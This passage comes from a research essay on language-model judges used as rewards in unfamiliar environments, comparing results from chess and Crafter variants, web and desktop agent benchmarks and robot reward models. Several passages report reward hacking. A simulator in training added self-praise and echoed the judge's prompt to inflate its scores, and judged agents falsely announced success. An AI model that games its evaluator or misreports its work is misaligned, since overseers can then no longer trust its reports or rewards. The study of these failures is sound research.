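Eldrow suggests that a short explanation is enough to correct a judge. Earlier experiments on reasoning were less encouraging. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on 11 tasks, each in its usual form and in a version with changed rules stated in the prompt. Some tasks ask for a verdict, as a judge's prompt does. In one, the model decides whether the first four moves of a chess game are legal when the knights and bishops have swapped starting positions. In another, it decides whether a conclusion follows from premises that contradict common sense.

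GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did substantially worse with the changed rules, though usually better than chance. To check whether the models had ignored the new rules, Wu and colleagues also asked an easy question about each change, such as where the knights now start. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly but still did worse on the main task. A model can evidently repeat a new rule and then fail to apply it, so giving a model the rules may not be enough to make it a good judge.

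In the logic task, all the models were right more often when the correct answer matched their belief about whether the conclusion was true in the real world. A judge whose old beliefs interfered in the same way would make more mistakes where the new rules differed from the old ones.

The models also seemed to do better with rules that people have written more about. They added numbers better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to the usual base 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap between its performance in base 10 and in most other bases but did not close it.

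Hints may have worked better in Eldrow for several reasons. Translating three colours is simpler than checking a chess opening from a new position, and a correlation can remain high despite occasional errors. The judge was also a newer model. All four models in *Reasoning or Reciting?* are now more than three years old, so the size of their losses is weak evidence about current judges. Wu and colleagues found that models that did better under the usual rules generally did better under changed ones, which suggests that at least part of the problem should shrink as models improve.

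*Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) changes the rules of a whole game, Crafter. Its variants contain the same objects as the original but give some of them different effects. In some worlds, lava is harmless, cows attack the player, or mining stone yields diamonds. Software checks that every achievement is still possible and that each world contains enough resources.

A GPT-4 agent played these worlds from text descriptions. For comparison, the reinforcement-learning algorithm DreamerV3 trained from scratch in each world for a million steps. DreamerV3 had no training text about Minecraft, so its results roughly indicate how hard each world is for a learner without prior knowledge. The table shows percentage scores based on how often the agents unlocked each of the 22 achievements. Task rules determine what each material yields and what the player needs to make things. Survival rules include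 how animals behave and what food does.

| What changed | DreamerV3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.2 | 8.0 |
| Task rules | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| Terrain and task rules | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Survival and task rules | 15.9 | 1.3 |
| All three | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The world with changed survival and task rules is the most informative. DreamerV3 scored slightly higher there than in ordinary Crafter, while GPT-4 lost more than four-fifths of its score, which is hard to explain by the game being harder in general. On another measure, which counts achievements and changes in health, DreamerV3 did get worse, from 11.5 to 9.6, but GPT-4 fell much further, from 7.7 to 1.5.

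When Tang and colleagues put the rules of this world in GPT-4's prompt, its score rose from 1.3 to 9.2. Stating the rules of ordinary Crafter also raised its score there, from 8.0 to 11.6. Explaining the rules therefore narrowed the gap between the two worlds from 6.7 points to 2.4. This partial recovery falls between the full recovery in Eldrow and the persistent gaps in *Reasoning or Reciting?*.

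When terrain and task rules changed together, GPT-4 lost about half its score, but DreamerV3, the control, lost about 70%. GPT-4's drop is therefore not clear evidence that outdated knowledge hurt it. The same is true of its result in the world with all three changes.

Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4 write down possible rules after each part of a task and use them later. After five attempts, the agent had found only about 28% of the true rules, and task rules were the hardest to discover. This suggests recorded play may be a poor substitute for a written explanation, at least for a 2024 model with little time to explore.

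In all these experiments, GPT-4 chose the actions and did not judge reward. A judge might do better because it sees the result of each action. But if it penalised the agent for stepping on harmless lava, it would discourage a useful shortcut. *WALL-E 2.0* (2025), a later system that also plays Mars, comes a little closer to judging because it uses a model of the world to assess whether the agent's current action fits how the environment works. However, it is assessing whether the action is possible, and reward depends on whether the action leads to progress.

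### What else could make the reward worse

A test of familiarity has to rule out difficulty for the judge as well as for the agent, because a changed rule can be harder to apply even for a judge that has never seen the old one. Wu and colleagues give the example of finding a note in a well-known melody that has been moved to another key. A model that remembers the tune in its usual key has to find the note there and then convert it, which takes two steps instead of one. Similarly, a rule that blue keys open doors except at night takes more reasoning to apply than one without the exception.

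A new game's captions may also be worse than NetHack's. NetHack's designers wrote its messages to be useful to players, but a researcher who builds a new game might write captions that leave out the event that matters. If the captions don't mention a key's colour, even a judge that knows the rules can't reward the right key. To avoid this, both games should use the same caption templates and record the same kinds of event. The judge also needs to see examples of the changed events.

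When a judge that works from images fails because objects look unusual, the failure can be mistaken for one caused by unfamiliar rules. Plain CLIP, for example, may have failed in Minecraft because the animals looked odd. *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game* (2022) offers a way to separate the two causes, with one variant of Crafter that changes what objects look like and another that changes how many there are. Agents train with one mixture of appearances and then play with another, which sometimes includes objects they have never seen. The study tests agents, but researchers could show the same variants to a judge. If its judgments changed when only the appearance did, the problem would be recognition, not knowledge of the rules.

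Wording can cause a similar problem in text, because reward models sometimes learn to favour superficial features of an answer. *DynaCF* (2026) trains reward models based on Qwen3, a family of open language models, using edited examples. Simple substitutions change the surface of an answer but preserve its main content, so a good reward model should rate both versions about the same. To show that a judge is responding to the rules rather than the words, a changed-rule test also needs the opposite kind of example, in which the caption stays the same but the correct verdict changes.

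### An experiment that would isolate familiarity

The cleanest solution is for researchers to control the text the judge is trained on. They could build one simple game with two mirrored sets of invented rules. For example, red berries would heal the player and blue ones would poison it in version A, and the reverse in version B. Everything else, including the maps and captions, would be the same, so neither version should be harder for an agent that starts from scratch.

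The researchers would then write a player's guide to each game in many different wordings. They would train one copy of an open language model on the guide to A and another copy on the guide to B. Davidson and colleagues have already trained models on invented facts in a similar way. Each copy would judge both games, with a prompt that states the goal but not the rules.

Let $J_{XY}$ be the accuracy in game $Y$ of the judge that read the guide to game $X$. The effect of familiarity is

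$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(J_{AA} - J_{AB}) + (J_{BB} - J_{BA})\big].$$

Suppose the judge that read guide A is right on 90% of pairs in game A and 60% in game B, and the other judge is right on 70% in game A and 80% in game B. Each judge does better in the game whose guide it read, by 30 and 10 points respectively, so $F$, the average, is 20 points. The differences are unequal because game A is 10 points easier to judge. This adds 10 points to one difference and subtracts 10 from the other, so it cancels in the average. If one judge is slightly better in both games, that cancels too.

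Changing the prompt would test the other two views. One version would state the true rules. If supplied knowledge can replace pretraining, $F$ should then fall to nearly zero. Another version would state the rules of the wrong game, as may have happened by accident in Eldrow, to show how often a judge follows those rules instead of what it learned in training. An easy question about the rules, like those in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, would show whether the judge had understood the prompt.

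The games should also contain some ordinary rules that neither guide mentions, such as keys opening doors. If general understanding is enough for these rules, both judges should do equally well on them. The researchers would need to report these results separately from results on pairs that depend on the berries, because good results on doors could otherwise hide reversed verdicts about poison.

Finally, the researchers should train agents on each judge's reward in each game, with several random seeds, and measure how well the agents do at the real goal. They should also train other agents on the true reward, to check that the two games are equally difficult. This stage would show whether a fall in the judge's accuracy is large enough to make agents worse at the real goal, which Eldrow's correlations can't show.

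A weakness of the design is that brief extra training on a guide may not have the same effect as pretraining on years of web discussion. A judge might override a rule from a recent guide more easily than one that appeared thousands of times in its training data. Researchers could vary the amount of text about each game to see whether the effect grows with more text. They would also have to keep the rules private until the experiment was over. Mars has been public since 2024, so a current model's training data may already include the fact that lava in Mars can be harmless.

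## Stronger judges in websites, robotics and new games

Nobody appears to have tested a current model on a pair of games with mirrored, invented rules. The nearest evidence comes from studies from 2025 and 2026 that tried newer judges in other settings. If more capable models need less familiarity, these models should judge reward better than older ones in environments they know little about. Motif's evidence for this was mixed, since a larger judge helped with Llama 2 but not with Llama 3.1. Most of the newer studies changed the task or the layout but not the rules, so they don't repeat Eldrow's test.

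### Scoring progress in five text environments

*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a language-model judge with other ways of estimating reward in five text environments. ALFWorld has household chores, such as putting a hot mug in a cabinet, and ScienceWorld has simple experiments, such as finding the melting point of lead. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and BlocksWorld is a puzzle about stacking blocks. TextWorld generates short adventure games with locked safes and keycards. The judge reads the goal and the record of play so far, then rates progress from 0 to 1 after each step.

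The test data contain 2,454 trajectories. In the successful ones, the true score rises evenly from 0 to 1 as an expert or a human shopper works towards the goal. In the failed ones, a program acts at random and the true score stays at 0. Shen and colleagues also added random steps at the start and end of successful attempts, so that a judge couldn't do well just by raising its score at every step. They measured the error with a distance based on correlation:

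$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the estimated and true scores. The distance is 0 for perfect agreement, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for an exact reversal. The last row of the table is StateFactory, Shen and colleagues' own method.

| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B as judge, no reasoning | 0.395 | 0.542 | 0.403 | 0.466 | 0.316 |
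| Qwen3-14B as judge, with reasoning | 0.370 | 0.371 | 0.356 | 0.436 | 0.211 |
| gpt-oss-20b as judge, with reasoning | 0.366 | 0.391 | 0.374 | 0.363 | 0.115 |
| StateFactory | 0.285 | 0.288 | 0.286 | 0.427 | 0.201 |

All the judges were most accurate in TextWorld, where a program generates each game, so nobody could have written a guide to it. The best result there, 0.115, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.97. The judges were less accurate in WebShop, although people have written far more about online shopping than about any one TextWorld game. Shen and colleagues suggest that TextWorld's tasks resemble checklists, which makes progress easy to follow. In these five environments, a judge's accuracy seems to depend more on how easy progress is to track than on how much the judge has read about the environment.

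This fits the view that general understanding is enough, at least when only the layout is new. None of the five environments has a rule that contradicts common sense. In TextWorld, for example, a keycard opens a safe.

Reasoning before answering reduced Qwen3-14B's average error from 0.424 to 0.349. In Klissarov and colleagues' 2024 comparison, removing step-by-step reasoning from the judge's prompt had made no difference. The most likely explanation is that Qwen3, unlike the older Llama 3, was trained to reason at length. Reasoning adds no facts about ScienceWorld, so the newer model must be making better use of its existing knowledge and the text it is given. Shen and colleagues inspected the reasoning and found that the models tracked the current state and the goal.

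StateFactory instead uses a language model to list the objects and their attributes, such as where the mug is, in each observation and in the goal. The reward is the average similarity between the two lists. This method had a lower average error than the best judge (0.297 compared with 0.322), but the judge did better in BlocksWorld and TextWorld.

Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to predict reward, training it on examples from one environment at a time. Its error was on average 138% higher in environments it hadn't trained on. The version trained on WebShop had an error of 0.242 there and about 0.71 in ALFWorld, BlocksWorld and TextWorld, so its scores in those three had no relation to progress. A model that gives everything unfamiliar the same score, like those in Kang and colleagues' experiments, could produce this pattern.

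By contrast, gpt-oss-20b, with no special training, was more accurate in TextWorld than the small model trained on TextWorld, whose error was 0.203. This shows that a capable general model can sometimes do without the specialised examples that a weak one needs, though the two models differ too much in size for this to be a fair test of fine-tuning.

### When the judge already has the answer

A capable judge can fail even when it has all the information it needs. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a clear case in ALFWorld. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict what the agent would observe after each action, because a model that can anticipate consequences should also act better. In one version, the reward came from Qwen3-235B-A22B, a judge with about 30 times as many parameters. The researchers gave the judge the predicted and actual observations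 and told it to give 1 only if the prediction included all the important information.

In one example, the action was to go to a countertop. The real observation listed an apple, some bread, two knives, a potato and several other objects. The prediction was only that the observation would describe the countertop's contents or indicate anything special about it. That would be true of any countertop, yet the judge gave the prediction the maximum score. Missing knowledge of ALFWorld can't explain the mistake, because the judge's prompt included the real observation.

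We can't tell from one example how common such mistakes were, but the effect on training was large. The table shows how often the trained models completed tasks in ALFWorld and in τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks. The model trained for τ²-Bench was the newer Qwen3-8B.

| Reward used to train the predictions | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Judge's score, anywhere from 0 to 1 | 3.6% | 33.7% |
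| Judge's score, either 0 or 1 | 14.5% | 31.3% |
| Similarity of embeddings | 32.6% | 38.8% |

Training with partial scores from the judge made the ALFWorld agent worse than it was before training. A plain comparison of embeddings worked much better than the large judge. On τ²-Bench, the judged reward harmed the stronger model less but improved it little.

The Qwen Team (2026) had related problems in *Qwen-AgentWorld* while training models to simulate seven kinds of environment, including command lines, websites and Android phones. A judge rated each predicted observation from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and consistency. The model in training learned to add praise for itself, such as a remark that an operation had succeeded and every field was correct. It also learned to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt. Both raised its scores without making its predictions more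 accurate.

The team tried two other judged rewards. For the first, the judge saw the real observation and chose which of two predictions was closer to it. Training was slow, partly because the judge's choice became unstable when both predictions were plausible but worded differently. For the second, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. This reward hardly worked. Once a prediction was almost identical to the real observation, the question had no useful answer and the verdicts were mostly noise.

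Training became stable when the team combined the five ratings with an exact check. For part of the data, a short program tested whether the prediction was right, and its results counted for a tenth of the reward. The team also told the judge which parts of an observation must match exactly, and removed the model's reasoning from the judge's input.

Command lines and websites are among the best-documented environments, so more familiarity with them would probably not have prevented these failures. The failures arose because training rewarded the model for whatever behavior the judge overrated. Most of the evidence about websites and robots comes from tests on fixed sets of trajectories, where no model is learning to exploit the judge's errors.

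### Verdicts on websites and desktop software

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 language-model judges on 1,302 attempts by agents to complete tasks on websites and in ordinary software. Experts labeled each attempt a success or a failure, and the paper compares the judges' verdicts with those labels. The tasks come from five existing sets. WebArena uses copies of common kinds of site, such as a shop and a forum, and VisualWebArena adds tasks that depend on images. AssistantBench sends the agent to real websites. WorkArena consists of basic tasks in ServiceNow, a program companies use to manage IT and personnel, and WorkArena++ has longer tasks in the same program.

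The main measure is precision, the percentage of a judge's accepted attempts that actually succeeded. The judges in the table read the agent's actions, its reasoning and a text outline of the final page. The last row shows the precision of the hand-written checks that come with each set of tasks.

| Judge | AssistantBench | VisualWebArena | WebArena | WorkArena | WorkArena++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
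| GPT-4o | 77.8 | 63.0 | 70.2 | 94.6 | 63.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.5 | 61.0 | 69.3 | 85.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.0 | 59.6 | 68.2 | 94.3 | 62.7 |
| Hand-written checks | 25.0 | 85.2 | 79.0 | 100.0 | 83.3 |

Task length explains the judges' precision better than familiarity with the software does. The judges were more precise on WorkArena, which uses ServiceNow, than on WebArena, which includes shops and forums, although we would expect them to be more familiar with shops and forums. Their precision was 18 to 32 points lower on WorkArena++ than on WorkArena, and WorkArena++ uses the same software but has longer tasks.

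Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds, which complicates comparisons between columns. If $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed, $R$ the share of successes the judge accepts and $F$ the share of failures it accepts, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}.$$

A judge that accepts 80% of successes and 20% of failures has a precision of 80% when half of all attempts succeed, but only 31% when one in ten does. Agents probably succeed more often at WorkArena's basic tasks, and this alone would raise the judges' precision there. An agent rarely succeeds at first in an environment that is new to it, so most of the attempts this judge rewarded early in training would be failures.

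The hand-written checks have the opposite weakness. Across all the tasks, they recognised only 55.9% of the successes that experts found, compared with 83.1% for GPT-4o. This is a problem for studies that use such checks as the correct answers. *CUAAudit* (2026) tests judges on Windows, Linux and macOS, which would be a useful range for studying familiarity. But it treats each benchmark's own verdict as correct, so when a judge disagrees with the benchmark, either could be wrong.

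In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 newer judges against human labels. They wrote new tasks for websites, Android, Windows and Ubuntu Linux, and collected 1,019 attempts of up to 100 steps. Three people labelled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. The best judges, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did reasonably well on the full set. On a harder subset of 284 attempts, no judge reached 70% accuracy and the average was 52%, about the same as random guessing. The subset consists mostly of attempts on which the human labellers had disagreed, so judges fail less often in ordinary use than these scores suggest.

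The judges often accepted failed attempts when the agent had announced success, and they rejected successful ones much less often. Sun and colleagues found that the judges relied more on the agent's account of its work than on the screenshots. The applications were ordinary and only the tasks were new, so this weakness has little to do with unfamiliar software. Self-praise similarly raised scores in *Qwen-AgentWorld*.

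Sun and colleagues improved two open models, with 9 and 35 billion parameters, by fine-tuning them on about 100,000 judgements with written reasoning. The second stage of training targeted false claims of success. These models came closest to the accuracy of the most reliable judges, at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the cost, and they were also less lenient on benchmarks outside their training. Learning to check claims therefore seems to transfer to new tasks more easily than what the small reward models of Shen and colleagues learned.

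The form of the observations made an even bigger difference in *EVIDENT* (2026), a test of agents that operate graphical interfaces. With the same judge and trajectories, agreement with human labels was between 58% and 72% when the judge received raw screenshots, and between 89% and 97% when software first extracted the relevant evidence from them. The judge knew the software equally well in both conditions, so the gap came from its difficulty reading the images.

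Two other studies support this. *BrowserArena* (2025) asked people and models to choose the better of two agents on live websites. GPT-4o agreed with people 79% of the time when it had only a text record, 48% with only animated screenshots and 68% with both, though this test covered only 25 tasks. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), the judge agreed closely with people on whether agents had passed intermediate checkpoints. Its errors came mainly from information missing from the screenshots, for example when another window covered the result.

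Most of these benchmarks measure only whether an attempt succeeded. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), people label whether each step makes progress towards a subgoal, which is closer to the information needed for a reward. Independent labels agreed closely (0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so people's labels of progress in ordinary software are evidently reliable enough to test judges against.

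Knowledge of particular systems may still matter to agents. In *OS-Omni* (2026), three leading models beat people on Linux, but the best model was 25.6 points behind people on macOS and 33.5 points behind on iOS. People had similar success rates on every system. One plausible reason for the models' weaker results on Apple's systems is that researchers have built many more training environments on Linux, though the systems also differ in how an agent controls them. The study measured how well models act, so judges would need to be tested on the same attempts to show whether their accuracy also drops on macOS and iOS.

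### Robot tasks left out of training

Tests with robots make it easier to control what a reward model has seen, because researchers can leave whole tasks out of its training. In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) did this in MetaWorld, the simulated robot arm. They started with SigLIP2, a general model that matches images to text, and used the similarity between an image and the written goal as the reward. They then fine-tuned the model on 132 expert demonstrations, none of which showed pressing a button, opening a drawer or opening a door.

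The table compares the original model with the fine-tuning method that did best on average. The first two numeric columns show how often the model picked the better of two moments in clumsy or random attempts. The last two show how well its reward followed an expert's progress, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed order) to 1 (perfect order).

| New task | Correct pairs, original | Correct pairs, fine-tuned | Expert's progress, original | Expert's progress, fine-tuned |
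|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | 40.5% | 76.4% | −0.56 | 0.95 |
| Open drawer | 42.1% | 67.0% | −0.29 | 0.90 |
| Open door | 57.3% | 65.0% | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Before fine-tuning, the reward tended to fall as the expert got closer to pressing the button, so an agent trained on it would have learned to stay away. Fine-tuning on demonstrations of other tasks with the same arm corrected this, which is good evidence that a reward model can learn about one task from related ones. The fine-tuned model still failed to follow progress on the door, and so did the models trained with every other method. Roy and colleagues conclude that tasks with several steps need better methods. But opening a drawer also requires the arm to reach an object and then move it, and the fine-tuned model handled that well.

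Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, trained a small network on top of fixed image and text models, using the true rewards from 24 tasks. They tested it on closing a drawer after training it only on opening one. The model picked the better of two observations 93% of the time for opening and 51% for closing, barely better than guessing. Rewording familiar goals reduced its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

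Part of the large drop comes from how the test defines reward. The true reward for closing the drawer is almost all or nothing, so it stays near zero during random attempts, while the model predicts gradual changes. On expert attempts the drop was smaller, with a rank correlation of 0.72 for closing and 0.94 for opening. Krack and colleagues also tried the model on a real robot. The predicted rewards looked sensible, but there were no true rewards to compare them with.

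Both studies tested a reward model on a new task with familiar physics. The models are also small and contain far less knowledge of the world than a large language model. The studies show that a reward model can fail on a new goal involving a familiar object, but not whether a much more capable judge would also fail. RoboReward found that larger vision-language models also judge robots poorly, which suggests that capability alone had not solved the problem by early 2026.

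### Agents in unfamiliar games

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, found that unfamiliarity causes another problem, this time for the model that acts. They trained small language models by reinforcement learning in five environments, using each environment's own reward instead of a judge. They tracked how often a single attempt succeeded and how often at least one of eight attempts did. The second rate falls when an agent settles on one way of playing and stops finding others.

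In ALFWorld and WebShop, training raised both the success rate for single attempts and the chance of solving a task at least once in eight attempts. In three puzzles, the chance of success in eight attempts fell, though not for every model. For example, in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate for single attempts rose from 16.3% to 25.6%, but its chance of solving a puzzle at least once in eight attempts fell from 47.3% to 34.0%. Chen and colleagues call this exploration collapse. All four small models they trained lost diversity in FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes. The evidence from Sokoban is mixed, since two of the four models became more likely to solve a puzzle within eight attempts.

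Chen and colleagues measured familiarity by perplexity. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a Sokoban board written in keyboard symbols had a perplexity of 163.9, although each square has only seven possible values. Descriptions from ALFWorld had a perplexity of 6.0. The unfamiliar part of Sokoban was the notation, since the game is well known and its rules have been on the web for decades. When they added the coordinates of the player, boxes and goals to the observation, the perplexity fell to 19.6 and the trained model's single-attempt success rate rose from 25.6% to 52.7%.

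Their full method, SPA, has the model play and trains it to describe the current state and predict the next one before ordinary reinforcement learning begins. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate in Sokoban to 59.8% with one attempt and 69.5% with eight. When an agent fails in an obscure environment, the cause may therefore be that the agent can't understand the state, rather than that the judge is wrong.

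The fastest recent progress in unfamiliar games has been on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trying things. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best verified score when the test was released in March 2026 was 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers.

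These scores are strong evidence that a capable model can play a game without having read about it. To win, it presumably has to recognise which discoveries bring it closer to the goal, which is much of what a judge does. But a player can test its guesses, for example by touching a blue square to see if that opens a door. A judge like Motif's has to choose between two captions without trying anything. A designer could give the judge a record of a player's experiments, as Zhang and colleagues did with recorded play in simpler games. ARC-AGI-3 scores only how well a model plays, so it doesn't test whether GPT-6 Astra could pick the better of two positions in a game it had not explored.

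## Deciding whether to trust a judge on an undocumented task

Before training an agent on a new task, a designer can run some easy checks of the chosen judge's knowledge of the environment, without waiting for someone to build two mirrored games and compare judges on them. These checks measure different things, and a judge can pass most of them and still reward the wrong events.

### Questions, perplexity and predictions

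The simplest check is to ask the judge to describe the task. Klissarov and colleagues did this in their NetHack and Wordle prompts, where the model had to describe the game before comparing anything. A wrong description is a clear warning, but a fluent one is weaker evidence that the judge understands the task. Kang and colleagues note that a language model tends to give plausible but false answers to questions about things outside its pretraining data.

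Specific questions with known answers are more informative. Kang and colleagues used them to measure how unfamiliar a topic was to Llama 2. For multiple-choice questions, they took the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct option. This is 0.11 if the probability is 90%, and 1.39 if the model gives four options equal probability. For biographies and plot summaries, they had the model write two texts and averaged the number of false claims. A designer could write 20 questions about a new task, such as which key opens the door. The answers would show whether the judge can state the rules, but not whether it applies them. For example, GPT-4 could usually say where the knights started on a rearranged chessboard but still misjudged the opening moves.

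Measuring perplexity requires only a text about the environment, not a set of questions. Perplexity equals $e^{-L/N}$, where $L$ is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole text and $N$ is the number of tokens.

Perplexities from different models aren't comparable, partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both assign a page of rules a total log probability of $L = -60$. If one model divides the page into 30 tokens, its perplexity is $e^{2}$, or 7.4. If the other divides it into 40, its perplexity is $e^{1.5}$, or 4.5. Dividing $L$ by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. But one model may also be better at predicting text of every kind, so a lower value doesn't show that it knows more about this environment.

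Perplexity values for different texts aren't comparable either, because they also depend on style, notation and repetition. PaliGemma's 16.03 on captions of the sweep-into task and the 6.97 for the rules of Eldrow come from different models and different kinds of text, so they don't show that sweeping an object into a hole was less familiar than Eldrow.

A fairer test keeps the model fixed and changes a single fact. The designer could compare $L$ for "The yellow key opens the door" and "The blue key opens the door". If the values are −11 and −14, the model assigns the yellow version $e^3$, or about 20, times the probability of the blue one. Some of that difference may only reflect how often people write about yellow keys, so the designer can make the same comparison in a sentence where the rule doesn't matter, such as "The yellow key is on the table". If yellow is still ahead by 2 there,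 only 1 of the original 3 is due to the door rule, and the model favours the wrong rule by a factor of about 2.7. This test shows which rule the model favours by default, but not whether it would follow a correction in the prompt.

Testing predictions comes closer to measuring the knowledge a judge needs. Klissarov and colleagues asked models to predict observations. They also showed the models two successive observations and asked which of two actions, one of them random, had led from the first to the second. The models again did poorly. For a new task, the wrong option shouldn't be random, because a model can often rule out a random option without knowing the rule. For example, if the agent uses the blue key, the two options should be that the door opens and that it stays shut.

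Even with good options, this test can be too strict, since a judge can rank events that it couldn't predict, as in NetHack. It can also be too lenient, because a judge may correctly predict that the door will open but fail to account for the dead-end room behind it.

### Letting the judge abstain

If a judge could recognise the limits of its knowledge, the designer could accept its verdicts when it gives them and use another source of reward when it abstains. Whether a model abstains at the right times depends partly on how its developers trained it. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 by reinforcement learning to answer a question or decline. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. As the questions became less familiar, the model guessed more if declining also lost 3 points, and declined more if there was no penalty for declining.

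The second set of rewards makes answering worthwhile only if the probability $q$ of being right satisfies

$$2q - 3(1-q) > 0,$$

which means $q > 0.6$. Under the first set, a guess can never score worse than declining, so the model had no reason to decline.

Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on example answers. When the examples answered unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the models learned to give that answer mainly to unfamiliar questions. When the researchers instead assigned the same number of these answers to questions at random, the models gave them about equally often regardless of how familiar the question was. So a judge that sometimes abstains doesn't necessarily do so where it lacks knowledge.

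These models were also tested on questions from the same collections as their training examples. A judge in a new game has no such examples, and a changed rule may look familiar, as in Eldrow, so the designer also needs to check the judge's abstentions against pairs whose order is known.

### Two hundred known pairs

The most direct check is to give the judge pairs of observations where the designer already knows which one shows more progress. For example, 50 of 200 pairs might depend on a rule unlike any the judge has read about.

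| Pairs | Number | Judged correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| Dependent on the new rule | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 200 | 155 | 77.5% |

The judge does worse than chance on pairs that depend on the new rule, even though its overall accuracy of 77.5% looks good enough to train an agent. A preference reward fitted to many such verdicts would score the better state 2.20 above the worse one in ordinary pairs, but 0.41 below it in pairs that depend on the new rule.

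If a share $w$ of pairs depends on the new rule, the judge's overall accuracy is $0.9(1-w) + 0.4w$. An agent that gets further into the task may meet the new rule more often, and at $w = 0.6$ the same judge is right only 60% of the time. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that results can become biased or unstable when a judge's performance is uneven across the test set, and its method allows separate error rates for different parts of the set.

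If a judge gets 20 of 50 pairs right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 28% to 54%, so it might only be guessing. If it gets 40 of 100 right, the upper end falls just below 50%. A designer who suspects that a rule reverses the judge's verdicts therefore needs about 100 pairs that depend on that rule, and adding ordinary pairs wouldn't help.

The pairs also have to be similar enough to test the rule. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows how easy comparisons can make a judge look better than it is. The paper measured how often Claude Sonnet scored a correct answer above a wrong one, counting ties as half. This measure is called AUC, and 0.5 is chance. On factual questions, the AUC was 0.855 when the two answers could belong to different questions, but 0.735 when both answered the same question. A judge can do well on the first comparison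 by giving high scores to answers to easy questions, since more of these are correct. Similarly, a judge could rank a player deep in the dungeon above one at the entrance without knowing what the blue key does. A better test compares two players at the same door holding different keys.

The designer should also count pairs for which the judge gives no verdict. Reasoning models sometimes reach their token limit before answering, and Chen and colleagues found that this happened mostly on questions the models couldn't solve. On a set of graduate science questions, DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 94.8% with unfinished answers excluded and 73.0% with them counted as failures. Motif drops pairs without a readable verdict. That is reasonable when building a dataset, but in a test it would make a judge look better than it is.

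Statistics that need no correct answers, such as how consistently a judge scores related items, can't replace the known pairs. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that these statistics describe the test set, and that answering any question about the judge itself requires either correct answers or several wordings of its instructions. Agreement between judges can't replace correct answers either, because two models that learned from similar text may make the same mistake.

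In an undocumented environment, someone has to find out which state in each pair is better. People who know the task can label the pairs directly. Otherwise, the designer can have a competent player continue from each state many times and compare the success rates. If the player succeeds 60% of the time from one state and 40% from the other, detecting the difference reliably takes roughly 100 attempts from each. Hundreds of pairs would require a very large number of attempts, so it makes sense to begin with the events that the judge rewards most, because an agent will seek those out.

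### Grading answers the judge couldn't produce

A judge may be unable to do the new task it is judging. Researchers have studied this with exam questions, because they can check both whether a model finds the right answer and whether it recognises it when shown.

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models answer questions from 21 tasks and then judge answers written by three weaker models. The judges did far better on questions they had answered correctly themselves. On MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B's F1 score as a judge was 88.8 on questions it got right and 32.7 on those it got wrong.

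Much of this gap comes from the questions rather than the judge's knowledge. When a strong model gets a question wrong, weaker models usually do too, so few of the answers being judged are correct, and this alone lowers F1. A judge that accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones has an F1 of 81 if 70% of the answers are correct, but only 47 if 20% are. This would also explain why Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, scored higher than Llama on questions it couldn't answer (54.9). It presumably failed many easy questions that other models got right.

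Lin and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly, while controlling for whether the judged answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never reached 0.5. The judges also leaned towards calling answers correct. Across the three main datasets, each judge accepted a share of answers 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites a similar, more recent finding that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

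Chen and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion. In their model, a judge without a reference answer works out its own answer and accepts another only if it matches. Let $c$ be the probability that the judge's own answer is right, and let $k$ be the number of possible answers. The judge then accepts a correct answer with probability $c$. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the other options, it accepts a given wrong answer with probability $(1-c)/(k-1)$. This gives

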